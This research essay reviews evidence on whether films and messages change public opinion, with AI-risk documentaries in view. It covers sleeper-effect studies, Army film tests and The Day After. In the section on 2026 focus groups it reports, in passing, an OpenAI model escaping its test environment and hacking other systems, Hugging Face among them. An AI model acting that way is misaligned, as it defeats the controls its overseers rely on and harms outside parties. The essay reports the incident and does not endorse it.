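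An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and messages about children also did well. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other without a comparison group, so it can't show how much any message changes anyone. A message could come last out of 18 and still make people more likely to write to a legislator than no message at all. Participants also reported what would move them to act, but the researchers did not observe whether they acted. The winning theme looks less promising in light of the researchers' own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought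 it was up to them to retrain.

The Harvard result also counts against part of the psychological argument. Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message that most people would actively dismiss, yet the talk based on the book of that name moved newcomers toward its view and none away from it. However, the attendees had chosen to be there, and an hour-long talk gives reasons that a slogan leaves out.

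Later findings have weakened the claim that the public shows no growing concern about extinction. The Observatory's figure for unprompted mentions rose from 24% to 34% after the paper came out. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script used warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was a real danger, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe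 no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are small, so this is suggestive at most. It fits the paper's view that people need concrete examples but contradicts its conclusion that extinction is the wrong subject. Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote on *The Day After*, which they say succeeded because viewers in 1983 could picture the ruins of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is the reason, a film about AI released after the break-ins of 2026 has an advantage over one released a year earlier. The paper's claim that voters give AI a low priority is better supported, and it fits The Argument's poll.

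### Video against text

The Observatory's finding that videos worked better than articles is weak evidence about the effect of the medium itself, because the videos and articles had different speakers and arguments. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, kept the content the same. They showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the images, or get nothing.

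People who watched the clips were more likely than people who read the transcripts to believe that the events had really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid clips. Their agreement with the message was only 0.08 higher for the advertisements and 0.11 higher for the Covid clips. Reading raised agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with getting nothing, so the video's total effect was about 0.15 for the advertisements and 0.25 for the Covid clips. The researchers think these results may overstate video's advantage, since a good article is probably more persuasive than a transcript.

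A newer experiment, *Let's Get Reel* (2026), compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated pictures, and a short text, all on foreign policy. The video did no better than the plain long text and marginally worse than the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected it to do best. All three beat the short text on nearly every measure. Length and detail seem to have mattered more than moving images, which is mildly encouraging for a feature documentary. But the clips in these experiments were far shorter than a film, and the participants had agreed in advance to watch whatever they were shown.

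Outside an experiment, people have to choose to watch a video. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, told MIT News in *Is watching believing?* that video may hold people's attention in a news feed better than text and so reach a wider audience. Similarly, a Netflix documentary may reach many people who would never read a long article about AI, even if it is only slightly more persuasive than the article.

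## Films shown to schoolchildren and soldiers in the 1930s and 1940s

Around 1930, the psychologists Ruth Peterson and L. L. Thurstone showed feature films to schoolchildren in small Illinois towns and surveyed some of them again up to 19 months later. During the Second World War, psychologists working for the US Army surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after a documentary and found that some of its effects on opinion were larger at nine weeks. That result began the dispute over such delayed increases, known as sleeper effects. The dispute is relevant to films about AI because some viewers will distrust the people who speak in them.

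### How Peterson and Thurstone measured attitudes

Peterson and Thurstone, in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933), measured attitudes with lists of roughly 25 to 45 statements. Each statement had a value that the children did not see, and a child's score was the median value of the statements the child agreed with. The scale of attitudes toward the Chinese ran from 0.5 for the most favorable statement to 11.5 for the most hostile. "The Chinese are different but not inferior" had a value of 5.2, and "I have no particular love nor hate for the Chinese" had a value of 6.5.

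The children filled in the scale at school a week or more before the film and again soon after it, usually the next morning. To measure attitudes toward crime, some also compared 13 offenses in pairs and underlined the one in each pair that they thought deserved the harsher punishment.

*Son of the Gods*, in which an admirable Chinese man raises a boy who believes the man is his father, had one of the larger effects. Among 117 students whom Peterson and Thurstone later surveyed again, the average score fell from 6.57 to 5.26, about the distance between the two statements above. *All Quiet on the Western Front* moved 214 students 0.68 points toward pacifism. *The Criminal Code* moved 276 schoolchildren 0.50 points toward leniency for criminals, and 246 college students by almost the same amount. After *The Birth of a Nation*, a film hostile to Black Americans, children in a town with no Black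 residents became much less favorable to Black people.

Several other films had little or no measurable effect. *Hide Out*, about a college bootlegger, did not change attitudes toward prohibition. *Alibi*, which the censors of a large city had banned as antisocial, changed 352 students' attitudes toward punishment by only 0.07 points. *Journey's End*, an antiwar film that Peterson and Thurstone thought "too sophisticated in its propaganda for high school children", had a very small effect in the town of Batavia. Peterson and Thurstone did not survey these audiences again, so they would have missed any sleeper effect.

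### What remained after as long as 19 months

Peterson and Thurstone returned to the towns where a film had clearly changed attitudes.

| Film | Attitude toward | Time after the film | Children surveyed | Share of the next-day change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Criminal Code* | Punishment of criminals | 10 weeks | 257 | 87% |
| *The Criminal Code* | Punishment of criminals | 9 months | 195 | 78% |
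| *Son of the Gods* | Chinese people | 5 months | 117 | 62% |
| *Son of the Gods* | Chinese people | 19 months | 76 | 60% |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Black people | 5 months | 350 | 62% |
| *Four Sons* | Germans | 6 months | 87 | 123% |
| *All Quiet on the Western Front* | War | 8 months | 138 | Reversed |

*The Criminal Code* had the steadiest effect. The 195 children who completed the study kept 88% of the change measured the next day after ten weeks, and 78% after nine months. With *Son of the Gods*, the children lost about two-fifths of the change in five months and hardly any more in the next 14 months. *Street of Chance*, which had made students harsher toward gamblers, also kept part of its effect after five months.

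None of the towns had a comparison group, so these are before-after results and the percentages are not strictly persistence ratios. Teenagers grow up a good deal in 19 months, and their opinion of Chinese people might have improved without the film. Only 76 of the 230 students who saw *Son of the Gods* took part in the last survey, partly because two classes had graduated. The next-day scores may also include a demand effect, because the children had to write their names on the form and could easily guess why they were answering the same statements again the morning after a special screening.

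Without a comparison group, the results from Paxton cannot show whether the effect of *All Quiet on the Western Front* on students lasted. The day after they saw the film, their average was 0.60 points closer to pacifism than before it. Eight months later, it was 0.30 points more favorable to war than before the film. Peterson and Thurstone could not explain this, suspected that other propaganda had reached the children, and were trying to find out what had happened in the town. The film's effect had lasted in full if students who never saw it also became 0.90 points more favorable to war in those months, but had reversed if such students did not change.

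The rise after *Four Sons* is also uncertain. The average moved from 5.66 to 5.19 the next day and to 5.10 six months later, and the further gain of 0.09 points among 87 children could easily be chance. Peterson and Thurstone thought this gain might be real, because the town, Genoa, had no theater that regularly showed films and the children had probably talked about this one a great deal. If so, those conversations would have added to the film's effect.

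The audiences in Genoa and in the town where children saw *The Birth of a Nation* had little information about the subject besides the film. Few of the children who saw *The Birth of a Nation* had ever met a Black person, so nothing in their daily lives contradicted it. Americans in 2026 often hear about AI and many use it, so an AI documentary is probably closer to the Paxton case, where other influences could easily outweigh the film.

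### Seeing two or three films

At Mooseheart, an Illinois community for the children of deceased members of a fraternal order, Peterson and Thurstone divided about 750 children into five groups and showed one of them no films. They first tested two antiwar films. On its own, *All Quiet on the Western Front* moved children 0.49 points toward pacifism and *Journey's End* moved them 0.33. Children who saw both moved 0.49 or 0.54 points, depending on the order, so *Journey's End* added little or nothing to the effect of *All Quiet on the Western Front*. The group that saw no film also moved 0.12 points toward pacifism, which may be chance.

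The second experiment used three films about crime and gave a different result.

| Films seen | Change toward leniency for criminals |
|---|---|
| None | -0.03 |
| *Big House* | 0.01 |
| *Numbered Men* | -0.04 |
| *Big House* and *Numbered Men* | 0.20 |
| *Big House* and *The Criminal Code* | 0.17 |
| *Numbered Men* and *The Criminal Code* | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.39 |

Peterson and Thurstone concluded that films without a measurable effect of their own can have one together. The evidence for this is weak, because the 0.20 for *Big House* and *Numbered Men* is only just significant by today's standard. The result for all three films is much stronger. Oddly, *The Criminal Code* had moved children 0.50 points by itself in the town of Watseka, more than all three films together did at Mooseheart. The same film can evidently have quite different effects on two groups of children in the same state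 and year.

Peterson and Thurstone surveyed the Mooseheart children again two and four months later. The crime films' effect did not shrink. It was 0.26 points right after the films and after two months, and 0.29 after four. But the antiwar films' effect fell from 0.46 points to 0.24 and then to 0.10, or 52% and 22% of its original size. Even these figures may be too high, because they measure change from the children's own starting scores, and the group that saw no film had moved 0.12 points in the same direction. If that shift was real and lasted, the effect of the antiwar films themselves was 0.34 points at first, 0.12 after two months and about zero after four.

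Both of the poor results for antiwar films come from around November 1931, in Paxton and at Mooseheart. Japan had invaded Manchuria that September, and the news may have made children in both places more willing to accept war. This is a guess, since other things also happened that autumn. But no comparable event seems to have changed opinion about the punishment of criminals, the topic on which the films' effects lasted best.

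### The Army's test of The Battle of Britain

In 1942 the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make documentaries explaining to recruits why they were fighting. Capra made seven, each about 50 minutes long, in a series called *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the Army's tests of the series in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Lowery and De Fleur describe these tests in detail in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*.

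The researchers studied *The Battle of Britain* most closely. It tells how British resistance in 1940 defeated the German air force and gave the United States time to prepare for war. Unlike Peterson and Thurstone in the Illinois towns, the Army researchers used comparison groups throughout. They paired companies of soldiers by age, birthplace and test scores, and showed the film to one company in each pair. To guard against a demand effect, they made the questionnaires anonymous, kept officers out of the room, and told the soldiers they were taking part in a general opinion survey. They printed "REVISED" at the top of the second questionnaire to explain why the men had to answer twice.

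About 4,200 soldiers took part in the main tests. The film taught them a great deal and changed their opinions on topics it directly discussed, but it had almost no effect on their willingness to fight.

| What the soldiers answered, about a week after the showing | Did not see the film | Saw the film |
|---|---|---|
| The British saved their planes by scattering them around the airfields | 21% | 78% |
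| Only determined British resistance kept the Nazis from conquering Britain | 48% | 70% |
| The Nazis bombed Britain in order to invade it | 43% | 58% |
| The Allies should demand unconditional surrender | 60% | 62% |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% |

General attitudes toward the British hardly changed either. Many recruits already thought well of Britain, and a man's wish to fight depended on his family, his fear of death and much else that a 50-minute film could not change. Viewers of an AI documentary might likewise learn how companies train AI systems, and agree with the film about why that is dangerous, without becoming more willing to write to a legislator.

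To see how long the effects lasted, the researchers used ten companies with about 1,400 men. Six companies, three of which had seen the film, filled in the second questionnaire five days after the showing (Lowery and De Fleur call it a week). The other four, two of which had seen the film, filled it in after nine weeks. Each man therefore answered only one follow-up survey, which avoids the risk that an early follow-up would affect later answers. The weakness is that the five-day and nine-week results come from different companies, and only two companies of viewers took the later survey.

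As expected, the soldiers forgot much of what they had learned. On a ten-item quiz, the film's effect after nine weeks was only about half its effect in the first week. But the effect had grown on more than half of the 15 opinion questions and shrunk on about a third. Hovland and his colleagues called this growth a sleeper effect. They had expected the effect on opinions to fade along with the facts, because they assumed that opinions depend on facts.

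The number of questions on which the film's effect increased is weak evidence that its effect on opinion grew over time. If the effect had stayed the same, chance would raise it on about half of the 15 questions and lower it on the other half, so eight or nine increases would be unremarkable. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) make a related objection in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* They point out that Hovland and his colleagues had no rule, set in advance, for which questions should show a sleeper effect, and reported it for only some of them. The experiment is better evidence that the film's effect on opinion outlasted viewers' memory of the facts it used to make its case. If an AI documentary works the same way, a follow-up quiz on what viewers remember would underestimate the film's lasting effect on their beliefs.

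### Forgetting and dissociation

Hovland and his colleagues offered several explanations for the growth. The one that most influenced later research was that soldiers who suspected propaganda would forget where the arguments came from sooner than the arguments themselves.

The Army's data don't fit this explanation well, because few soldiers distrusted the film. Lowery and De Fleur report that 65% thought *The Battle of Britain* gave a true picture, 33% thought it essentially true but one-sided in places, and only 2% thought it dishonest. Men who considered it propaganda did change their opinions less than men who considered it informative. But if only a small minority rejected the film at first, their later conversion could not have raised the average much.

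Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the explanation by attributing the same article to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. They gave Yale students a booklet of four articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters. The article on atomic submarines was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The source's name came at the end of the article. The students answered questions about the topics five days before reading, right after and four weeks later.

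| Results for 61 students who were present all three times | Right after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers correct, trusted source | 84.0% | 64.5% |
| Quiz answers correct, distrusted source | 81.5% | 66.7% |
| Net share who had moved toward the article's view, trusted source | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Net share who had moved toward the article's view, distrusted source | 6.6% | 14.0% |

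The students learned as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, and forgot it at about the same rate. Their opinions differed sharply by source at first and then converged, because the trusted sources lost nearly half their influence while the distrusted ones gained some. The later figures cover 122 readings of articles from distrusted sources, so the 7.4-point gain amounts to only about nine readings. The study also had no comparison group that read none of the articles, so outside news about steel or submarines could account for part of the gain.

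Most students still remembered the source after four weeks, including 55% of those who had distrusted it and disagreed with the article, so forgetting the source does not explain the gain. Hovland and Weiss therefore replaced forgetting with dissociation as their explanation. In their account, a student reads an article attributed to *Pravda*, learns its arguments and rejects them because of who wrote them. The student remembers both the arguments and the source, but the link between them weakens. When someone asks about atomic submarines a month later, the student recalls the arguments without thinking of *Pravda*, and so no longer has a reason to reject them. The student could still name the source if asked directly.

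Dissociation implies that reminding people of the source should bring the distrust back. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found this in 1953, when they reminded people of the message and its source before asking for their opinions again. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that anyone who thinks of the issue thinks of the speaker.

### Failures to replicate

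By the early 1970s, most of the social psychology textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the sleeper effect as established fact. Gillig and Greenwald had planned to use the effect to study something else, but they could not produce it. They ran seven versions of an experiment with a total of 656 people, who watched a videotaped message against the wide use of penicillin, against routine medical checkups or in favor of massive doses of vitamin C. Some were told that the message came from a medical researcher, and others that it came from a "nature therapist" opposed to modern medicine or that its content was not necessarily factual.

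Participants gave their opinions soon after the message and again 10 to 14 days later. Agreement with the distrusted source stayed flat. The experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a half-point increase on a 15-point scale, so they should have revealed a sleeper effect of any practical size. Agreement with the trusted source fell significantly when participants had not seen counterarguments beforehand.

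People who heard the vitamin C message from a distrusted source agreed with it less than people who heard no message, and the gap partly closed over the following two weeks. Without the comparison group, the result would have looked like a sleeper effect.

Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the earlier experiments. Apart from the 1949 Army study, none had reported a statistically significant increase in agreement with a distrusted source. Researchers had instead found that agreement fell over time for trusted sources but stayed flat or rose slightly for distrusted ones, and they called the significant difference between these trends a sleeper effect. This is only a relative sleeper effect, which can occur without the message becoming more persuasive.

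This criticism is right about the evidence available at the time, but seven failures to find a sleeper effect do not show that it is impossible. Participants in those studies generally knew the source before the message began, whereas the Yale experiment named it afterwards, and later work found that this difference matters.

### Seventeen experiments and differential decay

In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues listed the conditions required for dissociation to produce a sleeper effect. The message must be persuasive, the reason for distrust must completely cancel the message's effect at first, and the two must then separate in memory while the message still has some influence. Gruder's group had people underline the important arguments in a 1,000-word text against the four-day work week, then read a note saying the text was false. They found a sleeper effect when all these conditions held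 and none otherwise.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on what reliably produces the sleeper effect. In 16 of them, 478 people read short messages on computers about consumer products or political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. A discounting cue appeared before, alongside or after the message. Participants gave their opinions right away or after up to 20 more screens, all within one session.

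Only five of the 26 tests in these 16 experiments found a significant sleeper effect, and in four of those the cue followed the message. Twice the researchers found an effect with the cue after the message but failed to repeat it in the next attempt. On their measure of growth, where zero means no change and 0.2 is conventionally small, the average was 0.065 when the cue came after the message, which is tiny but reliably different from zero, and -0.016 when the cue came before or alongside it.

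The message and the cue were hard to balance. When Pratkanis and colleagues strengthened the message by asking people to write down its best argument, the cue made little difference, so there was no initial loss of persuasion to recover from. When they also had people rate the trustworthiness of the source, initial persuasion fell and a weak sleeper effect appeared. In a later version, agreement rose over the first few screens and then dropped.

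The last experiment repeated Gruder's with paper booklets and a six-week delay, which is closer to the conditions of a film. The sleeper effect was 0.30 when the disclaimer followed the full text and 0.23 when it followed a shortened one, though only the first was statistically significant. When the disclaimer came first, it was -0.08. Each group had only about 60 people. Together with the computer tests, these results are reasonable evidence that the order of text and disclaimer matters and that the effect exists under special conditions.

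Pratkanis and colleagues explained the results by differential decay. The message and the discounting cue push opinion in opposite directions with almost equal force, so the first survey finds little change. Both influences then fade, but the cue fades faster because people retain what they learned first for longer. The message is then mostly unopposed for a while, until it fades too.

In an invented example of how the two influences combine, the message's effect starts at 10 points and halves every eight weeks, while the cue's effect starts at -8 points and halves every two weeks.

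| Invented data: weeks after the message | Effect of the message | Effect of the cue | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | -8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | -4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | -2.0 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 | -0.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The total rises for about a month and then falls. A researcher who surveyed people at four weeks would therefore report a sleeper effect with a persistence ratio of 255%, while one who surveyed them at 16 weeks would see almost no change from the first day. At every date, people who received the message without the distrust cue are more persuaded than people who received both.

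Forgetting, dissociation and differential decay are hard to tell apart in practice. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that nobody can show conclusively whether a person has lost a memory or fails to retrieve it. Of the three, only differential decay predicts that the cue has to come after the message, and their analysis of the accumulated experiments supports this.

They also found larger sleeper effects among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message. This makes sense, because someone who did not follow the arguments has none to remember once the distrust fades. In the Army tests, soldiers with a college education answered 54% of a fact quiz correctly after the films, while those who had only finished grade school answered 16% correctly. If a documentary about AI has a sleeper effect, it is therefore more likely among attentive viewers than among people who had it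 on in the background.

### How likely is a sleeper effect for a distrusted AI film?

A film's effect on beliefs is unlikely to grow over time for the audience as a whole. For that to happen, the film would have to persuade viewers who distrust it, and their distrust would have to cancel nearly all of that persuasion at first. In a documentary such as *The AI Doc*, viewers usually learn who is speaking as the person starts to speak, and many will already have an opinion of Sam Altman or Eliezer Yudkowsky. This resembles the experiments in which people were given a reason to distrust the message before or with it, where Pratkanis and colleagues found no growth on average.

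Some of the speakers are also closely identified with their positions. A viewer who thinks about human extinction from AI may well think of Yudkowsky too, and Hovland and Weiss expected the distrust to last in such cases. News coverage would keep reminding viewers of the connection, much as Kelman and Hovland's reminder did. A participant in a laboratory experiment probably never heard of the "nature therapist" again.

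A delayed gain in persuasion is most plausible among viewers who found the film convincing and soon afterwards learned something discrediting, such as the reported grant to Tristan Harris's organization. The experiments suggest the gain would be small and would mostly make up for the effect of the discrediting news.

Even if distrustful viewers fully caught up with the rest, the film's average effect would still decline, only more slowly. Suppose 80 of 100 viewers trust a film and become 10 points more concerned about AI, while the other 20 distrust it and do not change. The average effect is 8 points. Three months later, the effect on the 80 has halved to 5 points. If the other 20 still have not changed, the average is 4 points and the persistence ratio is 50%. If a sleeper effect brings all 20 up to 5 points, the average is 5 points and the ratio is 63%.

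All of these experiments concern distrust that wears off. Gillig and Greenwald said that their results do not count against other kinds of delayed effect, which researchers had studied much less. An AI documentary seems more likely to gain influence later because events, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, seem to confirm it than because viewers forget whom they distrusted.

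## The Day After (1983)

On November 20, 1983, the American television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and many of the survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, die of radiation sickness. Although it isn't a documentary, it is closer to a film about AI risk than the films shown to schoolchildren and soldiers were. It warned of a danger to civilization, tens of millions of Americans saw it on one night, and several teams of researchers surveyed people before and after. They found that people thought more about nuclear war for some weeks, but their opinions on weapons policy barely changed.

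### The audience and the debate afterwards

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience at over 80 million. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, puts it at about 100 million, with the film on in 46% of all homes with a television (its rating) and 62% of homes watching anything at the time (its share). The US population was about 234 million, so between 34% and 43% of Americans watched. If the film had moved its viewers by an average of 10 points, national polls would have moved by 3 or 4 points, which a large poll could detect.

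An audience of that size also makes a good comparison group hard to find. Antinuclear groups had circulated advance copies and organized viewing parties, and conservatives had attacked the film for weeks. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents. Many people who missed the broadcast had still read or argued about it. In nearly all the studies, people also decided for themselves whether to watch.

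ABC followed the film immediately with a live 90-minute edition of its program *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the administration wanted to reduce the number of weapons. A panel that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the conservative editor William F. Buckley and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger then debated the subject. Kissinger called the film simple-minded. Surveys taken after that night therefore measure the combined effect of the film, the publicity and, for anyone who kept watching, the government's reply.

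### Opinions about nuclear weapons

Crossen and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. Views on defense, armaments and nuclear war did not shift. The one surprising change was a gain for President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, had wanted to discredit. Because both surveys took place that evening, they did not measure later effects.

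Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 university students an 18-item questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. They did not tell the students what the study was about, and they asked who had seen the film only after the second questionnaire. This reduced the risk that students would give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Viewers became more convinced of the harm a nuclear war would do, but their attitude toward arms control did not change significantly.

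The psychologist Susan Fiske's 1986 review, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites 14 reports, two of them news articles, that found the film had no effect on nuclear policy preferences. The surveys behind them ranged from national samples to single classrooms and were taken minutes to months after the film. They are good evidence against a large effect on policy views, immediate or delayed, but weaker evidence against a small one, because a classroom survey would miss a change of two or three points.

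The film had little room to raise support for arms control, since 77% of Americans already favored a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. It also didn't address the questions that divided people. In Nelson and Slem's first questionnaire, students' views on arms control correlated with their beliefs about Soviet intentions and the importance of nuclear superiority. A viewer could come away horrified by nuclear war and still think that a large arsenal was the best way to prevent one. Similarly, a documentary might convince someone that AI could be catastrophic, but they may still oppose a treaty because they expect China to break it.

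A smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985), covered 63 undergraduates who answered questionnaires before and after the film and another 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare, so the difference between the groups came partly from the non-viewers. The publicity may have made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the film's images, so their thoughts were less grim.

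If that is right, the film's effect was larger than the change in its viewers' opinions, because the opinions of students who did not watch moved in the opposite direction. But students who skipped such a widely discussed broadcast may have differed from viewers in other ways that affected how their opinions changed. Most other studies of this kind did not find this pattern.

### How much people thought and worried about nuclear war

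For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the film, people had nuclear war on their minds more, rated their chances of surviving one as lower, were less willing to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Many of these changes occurred in the whole sample, including people who had not watched, so Schofield and Pavelchak attribute part of the impact to the controversy around the film.

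Nelson and Slem, by contrast, found that only students who had seen the film became significantly more anxious. They started surveying about a week later than Schofield and Pavelchak, so publicity might have worried their non-viewers before the first questionnaire. Students may also have followed the news less than the adults in a household survey.

According to Fiske, the extra attention faded after several weeks, and one research team thought that the media coverage had caused it rather than the film. A study from around 1970 supports the idea that films of this kind affect attention and feelings more than policy views. It found that audiences of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a short film about the atomic bombings, became more anxious and less willing to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences.

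Polls that repeated the same question in 1983 show how much the public already worried before the film.

| Poll ending | Worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| June 27, 1983 | 51% |
| September 22, 1983 | 59% |
| *Film airs, November 20, 1983* | |
| December 8, 1983 | 60% |

The 8-point rise came between June and September, during which a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. From September to December, the share grew by one point, well within the margin of error. Powell thinks the public may already have been saturated with worry.

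People did give nuclear war a higher priority. In a December 8 poll, 18% named it or a related issue as the country's top concern, compared with an average of 9% in that year's polls, though 52% named the economy. The film may have contributed to the rise, but Soviet negotiators also walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Sagan had publicized his theory of nuclear winter three weeks before the film aired, warning that smoke from burning cities would block the sun.

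### Mood after three days

Psychiatric associations had warned that the film might cause distress, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff in case it did. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) tested whether the film caused distress in 37 people who watched it at a Unitarian church, in a medical school classroom or at home. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about their current feelings right before the film, right after it and at home 72 hours later. One participant wrote "drained" on his questionnaire and dropped out. On a 20-item anxiety scale, the average rose from 40.9 right before the film to 54.7 right after it.

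Only 19 people returned the last set of questionnaires. Their scores had essentially gone back to where they started.

| Average score of the 19 who answered all three times | Before | Right after | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (20-item scale) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Anxiety (checklist) | 10.1 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Depression (checklist) | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility (checklist) | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

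The sample is tiny and includes 13 people who were already active in groups concerned with nuclear war. Nobody knows how the other 18 felt after three days. Still, a strong but brief reaction is plausible, and the immediate effect on mood wasn't unusual for an upsetting film. In an earlier study, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop raised men's scores on the same anxiety scale by 14 points, compared with 11 points for the men who watched *The Day After*.

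Fiske cites a study that found the film's emotional impact lasted at least a couple of weeks. The two results are compatible if viewers stopped feeling anxious within days but still reported more worry when a researcher asked them about nuclear war. An AI documentary could easily have both effects, and a survey on the night of the screening would not distinguish them.

None of these teams seems to have followed viewers for long. Nelson and Slem stopped after ten days. Fiske mentions surveys taken months later but does not give their dates. The latest contact with a known date came six months after the broadcast, when the New York Times talked to several high school students. One said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their vote that fall, and that the film probably had something to do with it. Another said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and thought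 it was a flop. It is unclear how typical either student was.

### Readiness to act

Steyaert's study started from the prediction that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing them how to remove the danger. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to affect events after the broadcast, but that more of them, especially viewers, intended to take part in antinuclear activities.

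Viewers did little in response to the film. Crossen and colleagues checked communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 80,000 to 100,000 viewers, and most callers supported the film. Hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. People did contact antinuclear groups, but according to Fiske they mainly wanted information.

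The antinuclear groups had tried to make it easier for viewers to act. One had licensed the number 800-NUCLEAR and wanted to advertise it during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or in the following 48 hours, when viewers were probably most receptive. The QR code at the end of *The AI Doc* avoids that problem, and Fiske's review suggests that *The AI Doc*'s message about public pressure could matter a great deal. Antinuclear activists were not much more opposed to nuclear weapons than other Americans, but they thought about the issue more and believed that citizens could affect it.

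### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

Some of the film's admirers think its effect on President Reagan mattered more than its effect on the rest of the audience. In GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023), David Craig, a television producer and professor who wrote a book about the film, credits it with reversing Reagan's nuclear policy but calls the change in public opinion "nominal".

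Reagan took the film seriously. He watched a tape of it at Camp David on October 10, 1983, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day that it was powerfully done and "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983). But he seems to have concluded that he should continue what he was doing. According to Overpeck, he resolved to keep a deterrent and make sure a nuclear war never happened. He ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defense he had announced in March, and still insisted on placing new American missiles in Europe. He had already said in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

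Reagan wrote about the film again in his diary on November 18, two days before the broadcast. He considered it antinuclear propaganda and planned to have the administration present it as a reason to continue its policy. Shultz did roughly that on *Viewpoint*. Gizmodo similarly concludes from the diary that Reagan thought the film validated his tough approach to the Soviet Union.

The best argument on the other side comes from the political scientist Beth Fischer, who thinks Reagan turned toward better relations with Moscow early in 1984 because his own views had changed. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, she rejects two other explanations: that he wanted to look moderate in an election year, and that his advisers had taken control of policy. Fischer attributes the change to the shooting down of the Korean airliner, the film and a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. All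 three happened within about three months, so it is hard to tell how much the film contributed. The Hoover Institution also calls the policy change itself "alleged".

Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Television* partly credits the film, along with the nuclear freeze movement and a large rally in June 1982, for the intermediate-range missile treaty that Reagan signed in 1987, four years after the broadcast. The Cipher Brief's *Apocalypse Now and Then* notes that historians disagree about what ended the Cold War and that Craig's book makes little effort to assess the film's role.

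Powell repeats a story that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram saying his film had played a part in the arms negotiations. Powell's source is a later book, not the telegram itself, and Meyer has called the story a myth. Reagan's diary is much better evidence, and it supports a strong emotional reaction to the film but not a change of policy. Overpeck seems right that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy.

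### Backlash and public replies

Reagan's gain looks like a backlash, since Meyer made the film partly to discredit the president's policies. Overpeck also cites a poll, reported in Time magazine, in which support for Reagan's nuclear defense policies was higher after the film and fewer people thought nuclear war was likely.

However, a backlash against an antinuclear film should have made people more favorable toward nuclear weapons, and Crossen and colleagues found no such change. They describe Reagan's gain as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, people's tendency to support their president when the country is in danger. Viewers may have accepted that nuclear war would be horrible and then trusted Reagan to prevent it. Shultz's interview could have encouraged this. Someone who believed both the film and Shultz would have ended the evening more afraid of nuclear war and more supportive of Reagan.

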